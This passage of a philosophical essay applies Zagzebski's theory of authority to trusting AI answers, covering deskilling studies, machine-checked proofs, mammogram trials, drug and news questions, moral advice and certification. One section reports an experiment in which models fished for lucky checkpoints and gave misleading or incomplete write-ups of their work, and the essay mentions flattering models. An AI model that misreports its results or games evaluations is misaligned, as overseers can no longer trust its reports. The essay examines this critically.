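She also argues that the missing motive might matter in practice, because someone with the right motives will more reliably go on helping. The imaginary shop experiment partly supports her, because training an assistant for customer satisfaction quickly made it less truthful. But this doesn't show that only real caring can make good teaching stable. If a developer trained a model to improve what students can do without it, and kept testing for this, the model's teaching might be steadier than that of many people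 who care.

### Skills lost and gained

A user's own skill affects how much of the credit she can claim and whether she can catch the model's errors. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable answers give people less reason to understand things for themselves, so relying on models could gradually weaken the habit of examining reasons. A few studies have measured something close to this predicted effect.

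Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI program that marks possible polyps on the screen. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the program. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

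If the program caused the drop, it reduced detections by about a fifth within months. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. It also can't show whether the doctors would recover with practice. And the program marks images; it doesn't converse.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. While practising mathematics, some students could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others could use a tutoring version with teachers' hints and instructions not to give the answer away. A control group had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used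 the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as it.

This fits Cassinadri's distinction between substitutes and complements, as does a smaller experiment in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had the assistant write the code, though the people who asked may already have been keener to learn.

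AI can also help students learn. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson with a specially designed AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. They were tested right after the lessons, so the results don't show how much they remembered months later.

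The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. A conscientious user may therefore be unable to tell by reflection whether she is keeping a skill. A pharmacist who consults a model every day could find out by working through a few drug interactions on her own each month before looking at the model's answers.

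## Cases in which the account supports trust, and cases in which it does not

Zagzebski never drew up a test for believing a machine, but one can infer a test from what she wrote about authority, virtue and the value of knowledge. On this reading, her account supports trusting a model's answer when five conditions hold:

- The model is likelier than the user to be right on this kind of question.
- The evidence for that does not come only from the model.
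- The user has no defeater for the answer.
- The checking she has done fits what is at stake.
- She wants a true answer rather than an understanding of the subject.

A user can fairly demand independent evidence that a model is reliable, even though Zagzebski demands none for people's own eyes and memory. People can't avoid trusting their own faculties, but a user can check how a model did on tests that other people have run. If she asks the model whether it is reliable about medicines and it answers "yes", she learns almost nothing, since an unreliable model might well give the same answer.

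### Stakes and checking

The condition on checking comes from Zagzebski's claim, in the paper with the espresso argument, that when an act is morally important, it is wrong to form the belief it is based on without respect for the truth. She treats this as a requirement on motives, so the believer must value truth or at least not neglect it.

Zagzebski makes a stronger claim about praise. She holds that people get moral credit for an act only if they also get credit for the truth of the belief behind it, which in her view roughly means that they must know it. Suppose a mother gives her child two medicines because a chatbot called them safe, and she would have believed any chatbot. She gets no credit for treating the child well, even if the child recovers. In a note, Zagzebski allows that someone whose belief is false only through bad luck generally deserves some credit, provided that they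 cared enough about the truth and did what intellectually virtuous people do.

Zagzebski doesn't say how much checking is enough, but someone who cares about a belief in proportion to what depends on it will normally check more before giving a child medicine than before answering a quiz question.

A reliabilist could object that the stakes have no bearing on whether a belief is justified. The evidence that two medicines are safe together is equally good whoever takes them, so high stakes give the mother a reason to delay the dose but no reason to doubt the answer. The objection is fair, and on both views she should ask the pharmacist first. If she gives the dose without asking, the reliabilist can say that she acted recklessly on a justified belief, while Zagzebski would say that she was wrong even to believe the answer.

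### A proof that a computer has checked

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than ordinary computers need. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

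Scott Aaronson, who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with Andris Ambainis, at first had to take its proof on trust. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he hasn't yet understood the proof. He believes it because Lean has certified it and human experts have gone through it and understood it.

His trust hardly depends on how reliable the model is, because Lean is the authority and checks the proof independently. Even if 99 of the model's 100 attempted proofs were wrong, the one Lean accepted would be as good as any other proof Lean accepts. People still have to confirm that the formal statement Lean checked means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, but that takes much less time than following the proof.

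For some proofs, there is little alternative to trust. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

A Lean certificate gives a reader a true belief without giving her understanding. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that only some of them had Lean certificates and that people had so far understood hardly any of the proofs. One of the certified results settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove. She had excellent reason to believe the theorem, but she found much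 of the text unclear and that evening had little grasp of why the theorem was true.

A certificate also doesn't cover what people say about a theorem. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson explains that the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for factoring large numbers. Someone who asks a chatbot what the theorem implies is relying on the chatbot, not on Lean.

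The rival theories have nearly the same implications for the proof itself. Aaronson could count his own reasons for expecting the conjecture to be true under a total evidence view, and would set them aside under strict preemption, but those reasons change his confidence very little once Lean has certified the proof. Zagzebski might hesitate to say that a reader who only hears about the certificate *knows* the theorem, because that reader did so little to get it right.

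### Mammograms in a tested procedure

The evidence for trusting an AI's reading of a mammogram has to come from what happens to patients, because no program can verify the reading as Lean verifies a proof. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

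| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, which also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). The difference in the number of cancers found between screenings may be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. But the researchers aimed only to show that the AI procedure was not more than 20% worse, and they succeeded.

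A woman invited to this kind of screening has good grounds to trust it. She can't read a mammogram herself, and the evidence comes from a randomized trial rather than from the program. But she should trust the whole procedure, including its radiologists and its rule for second readings, rather than the program alone. Sánchez also describes smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer, so a hospital that used the same program differently might get worse results. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

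A person can trust the procedure without believing that every woman it flags has cancer. For every 1,000 women screened, it calls back about 15 who are healthy and about six who have cancer, so a woman who is called back probably doesn't have it. A clear result doesn't rule out cancer, because screening misses about one cancer in five.

Suppose a woman finds a lump a month after radiologists gave her a clear result. A total evidence theorist would tell her to weigh the lump against the result. Grundmann's limited preemption also allows this, since the radiologists didn't know about the lump. Under strict preemption, she could not use the lump as evidence about whether she has cancer, and Zagzebski would have to say that it still supports a different belief, that she should see a doctor. All three views can explain why she should see a doctor, but the total evidence view gives the most natural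 explanation.

### The two medicines, with and without a source

The woman with the two medicines has no such trial to rely on. If she has no training and the chatbot gives no source that she can open, she may be right that it is more likely than she is to answer correctly, but she has no evidence for this outside the conversation. If she means to take the tablets, she should treat the answer only as a reason to ask her pharmacist.

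Her position is much better if the answer links to a regulator's leaflet and she reads it. The leaflet is then her authority, and she has used the chatbot only to find it. She must still check that the leaflet covers both medicines, takes account of any illness she has, and agrees with the answer. However, a BBC/EBU toolkit on AI answers to news questions lists invented links and sources that people can't easily reach among the common faults. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so many users would never discover these faults.

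A pharmacist can make more use of an unsourced answer. For a common pair of medicines, she may be as reliable as the model, so it isn't an authority for her, although a matching answer may reassure her. For a rare pair, she can judge whether the explanation is plausible and then look the pair up.

But knowledge is only partial protection. In a trial Sánchez describes, wrong advice from a model misled doctors who had training in AI literacy. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. So experts can follow a model when it is wrong and fail to benefit when it is right. GPT-4 is now an old model, and neither trial was about drug interactions, but a pharmacist has little reason to assume she would avoid both mistakes.

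The theories disagree most about the woman who opens nothing. Suppose she simply believes the answer, and the model is in fact right on 99% of such questions. A reliabilist who assesses her habit of believing this model can call her belief justified. A total evidence theorist would give the output only modest weight if she has learned nothing about the model's accuracy.

Zagzebski's own writings support two different judgments of the woman's belief. Under her earlier definition, it is justified if a careful person in the same circumstances might have held it, whatever the woman's own motives. Her condition on moral stakes, however, makes the belief impermissible if the woman neglected the truth and is about to give the tablets to her child. The condition on stakes is surely more useful to the woman, because following it means opening the link before she gives the dose.

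### The day's news

Answers about the news go out of date much faster than answers about whether two medicines are safe together, which very probably won't change in a week. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of the answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

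The 45% figure can include true answers that credit the wrong newspaper, so it is not an error rate. The 20% figure is closer to one, and it implies that about four in five answers had no major inaccuracy. The study tested 2025 models, and the EBU had already seen improvements since an earlier BBC study.

Newer tests are more favourable, but they measure something different. In the summer of 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, every chatbot they asked caught the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the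 chatbots debunked most of the false stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes audits in which chatbots could get the facts right and still fail on context and judgment, subtly legitimizing conspiracy theories.

So a chatbot may be good at rejecting a false story that fact-checkers have already covered but poor at describing this morning's vote in parliament. A user who has heard nothing about the vote is less likely to be right about it than a chatbot that avoids major errors four times in five. But she could read a broadcaster's own report just as quickly, and a careful person would compare the chatbot with that. If she knows about the sourcing problems, she also has an undercutting defeater for any news answer without a source.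 The test therefore supports using a chatbot to find reports or look into an old rumour, but not believing its unsourced details about a breaking story. Many people face this choice. In the Reuters Institute figures cited in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 10% of respondents use chatbots for news, and the share is rising.

A total evidence theorist can still give an unsourced answer some weight, roughly in proportion to how often such answers have been right. Preemption is less helpful with a mediocre source, because it applies only to authorities.

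### A model's report on its own work

Users increasingly ask models to do a task and then report on the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that shows why such reports need separate evidence. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and asked them to invent a new method for training models. It then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

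Both models had trouble making progress. They reran nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. In their write-ups, both models also barely acknowledged the existing work their methods drew on. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% once Epoch AI counted only legitimate improvements and allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

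The only evidence of success in the write-ups came from the models, so the test doesn't support believing them. The write-ups left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Reading more carefully wouldn't have been enough to discover this because, as Owen and Bye point out, the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The researchers had to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of handing over the work.

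This was a single task, and better models have appeared since. But GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose training text probably included the human method, got the highest score by building on a partial version of that method and didn't mention it.

PSI's system also produced its own result when it wrote its proof, but Lean could check that proof without relying on the model's claims about it. A user who delegates work to a model would therefore do well to ask for something that she or a program can test, such as code with tests she chose herself.

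None of these theories supports taking such a write-up at face value. A total evidence theorist could still use parts of it. For example, if training rewards apparent success, a model's admission that its method failed is more credible than its claim that the method worked.

### Moral advice

Zagzebski thinks a person can be justified in taking a moral belief on authority in the same way as any other belief. She argues that it is incoherent to hold that nobody should take a moral belief from someone else, though she thinks this is probably the dominant view about morality. In her account, people can't get moral *understanding* through testimony, although others can help them towards it.

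Suppose a man promised his father never to move him into a care home, and the father now needs more help than the son can give. A good model can tell the son what care his father's illness requires and what different homes provide. The son also asks it whether he should break his promise. He can't look up the model's accuracy on such questions, as he could for drug interactions, because there is no set of answers that everyone accepts.

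The son could ask instead whether a belief taken from the model would survive his own reflection, which is Zagzebski's other standard for authority. But a flattering model can make almost any belief survive, so if he has already half decided, its agreement is very weak evidence that his decision is right.

The philosopher John Cottingham objected that moral systems have developed through historical accidents, so people's reflection may be a poor guide to which human authorities they should trust. Zagzebski replies that people can recognize wisdom across historical periods, as they do with Jesus, Socrates and the Buddha, and that traditions protect such insights from the changes of each age. A model's training text includes much of what those traditions produced, but its developers decide which parts shape its advice and may decide differently for the next version. Zagzebski also thinks that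 admiring someone can be a reason to trust that person's beliefs, but a user can't admire how a model has lived.

A reliabilist would accept moral advice from a reliable model but has no agreed way to identify one. A total evidence theorist could count the advice as one opinion among several. Zagzebski allows greater trust than this in wise people and in the believer's own communities, but nothing in her argument justifies the same trust in a chatbot.

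The son may benefit most from help that doesn't depend on authority. The model might ask whether his father had this illness in mind when he asked for the promise. If the son sees why that matters, he has his own reason and no longer needs to trust the model on that point.

### When the user cannot judge the source

Many users can't tell whether a model is more likely to be right than they are, or whether the evidence for this is independent. Zagzebski thinks a community can have authority for its members. A member is justified in believing what "We" believe if she conscientiously judges that the result will survive her reflection better than what she would work out independently of the community. Zagzebski developed the idea partly with religious communities in mind, but a patient who relies on a drug regulator does something similar.

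If a model is certified, a layperson can judge whether the certifier is reliable instead of judging the model directly. This is often easier, since a layperson may be able to find out whether the certifier publishes its tests, takes payment from the developer, or has ever withdrawn an approval.

Sánchez gives an example of what a certificate can rest on. In a trial with 900 people, a program that looks for eye damage from diabetes detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without it. These results met targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals were already using a program for predicting sepsis when outside researchers tested it and found a discrimination score of only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. So a hospital's use of a program is weak evidence that it works.

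Certificates can also go out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammogram reader that had clearance in the United States and Europe. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. The Swedish trial used the older version's top score to decide who got a second radiologist, so switching even to an improved version changes the procedure that the trial tested. Companies often replace chatbots, so a useful chatbot certificate would have to name the version and the kind of question, and someone would have to repeat the tests after each change.

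Expert consensus can help in the same way, if the experts are clear about their evidence. *ESR Essentials*, from the European Society of Breast Imaging, points out that AI did better than radiologists in specially arranged reading studies but only about as well as they had done in past screening programmes, which a layperson could not easily have discovered. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by another expert panel, is less careful. It says the additional cancers in the Swedish trial suggest a genuine benefit rather than overdiagnosis, although the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis. The panel may be right, but its readers could easily think the trial had settled the matter. Two panels that rely on the same trial also provide little more evidence than one.

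Someone who trusts a certificate is at the end of a chain that runs from the testers through the certifier to her. Discussing religious tradition, Zagzebski considers the worry that people further along such a chain are less justified than those at the start. She accepts John Schwenkler's reply that real traditions add separate chains, double-checking and supervision. Certification can have all three, if different laboratories repeat the tests and somebody monitors the product after approval. She also agrees with C. A. J. Coady that people with power in an institution tend to protect it, and says that a community must listen to outside criticism and internal dissent. A certifier that depends on developers' fees would especially need such criticism.

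The woman with the two medicines may find no AI system certified to answer her question. The mammogram reader and the eye program each do one job, and a general approval of her chatbot for medical questions would be little evidence that it is reliable about a rare pair of drugs. Her pharmacist's licence is also a certificate, and it covers checking whether medicines are safe together.
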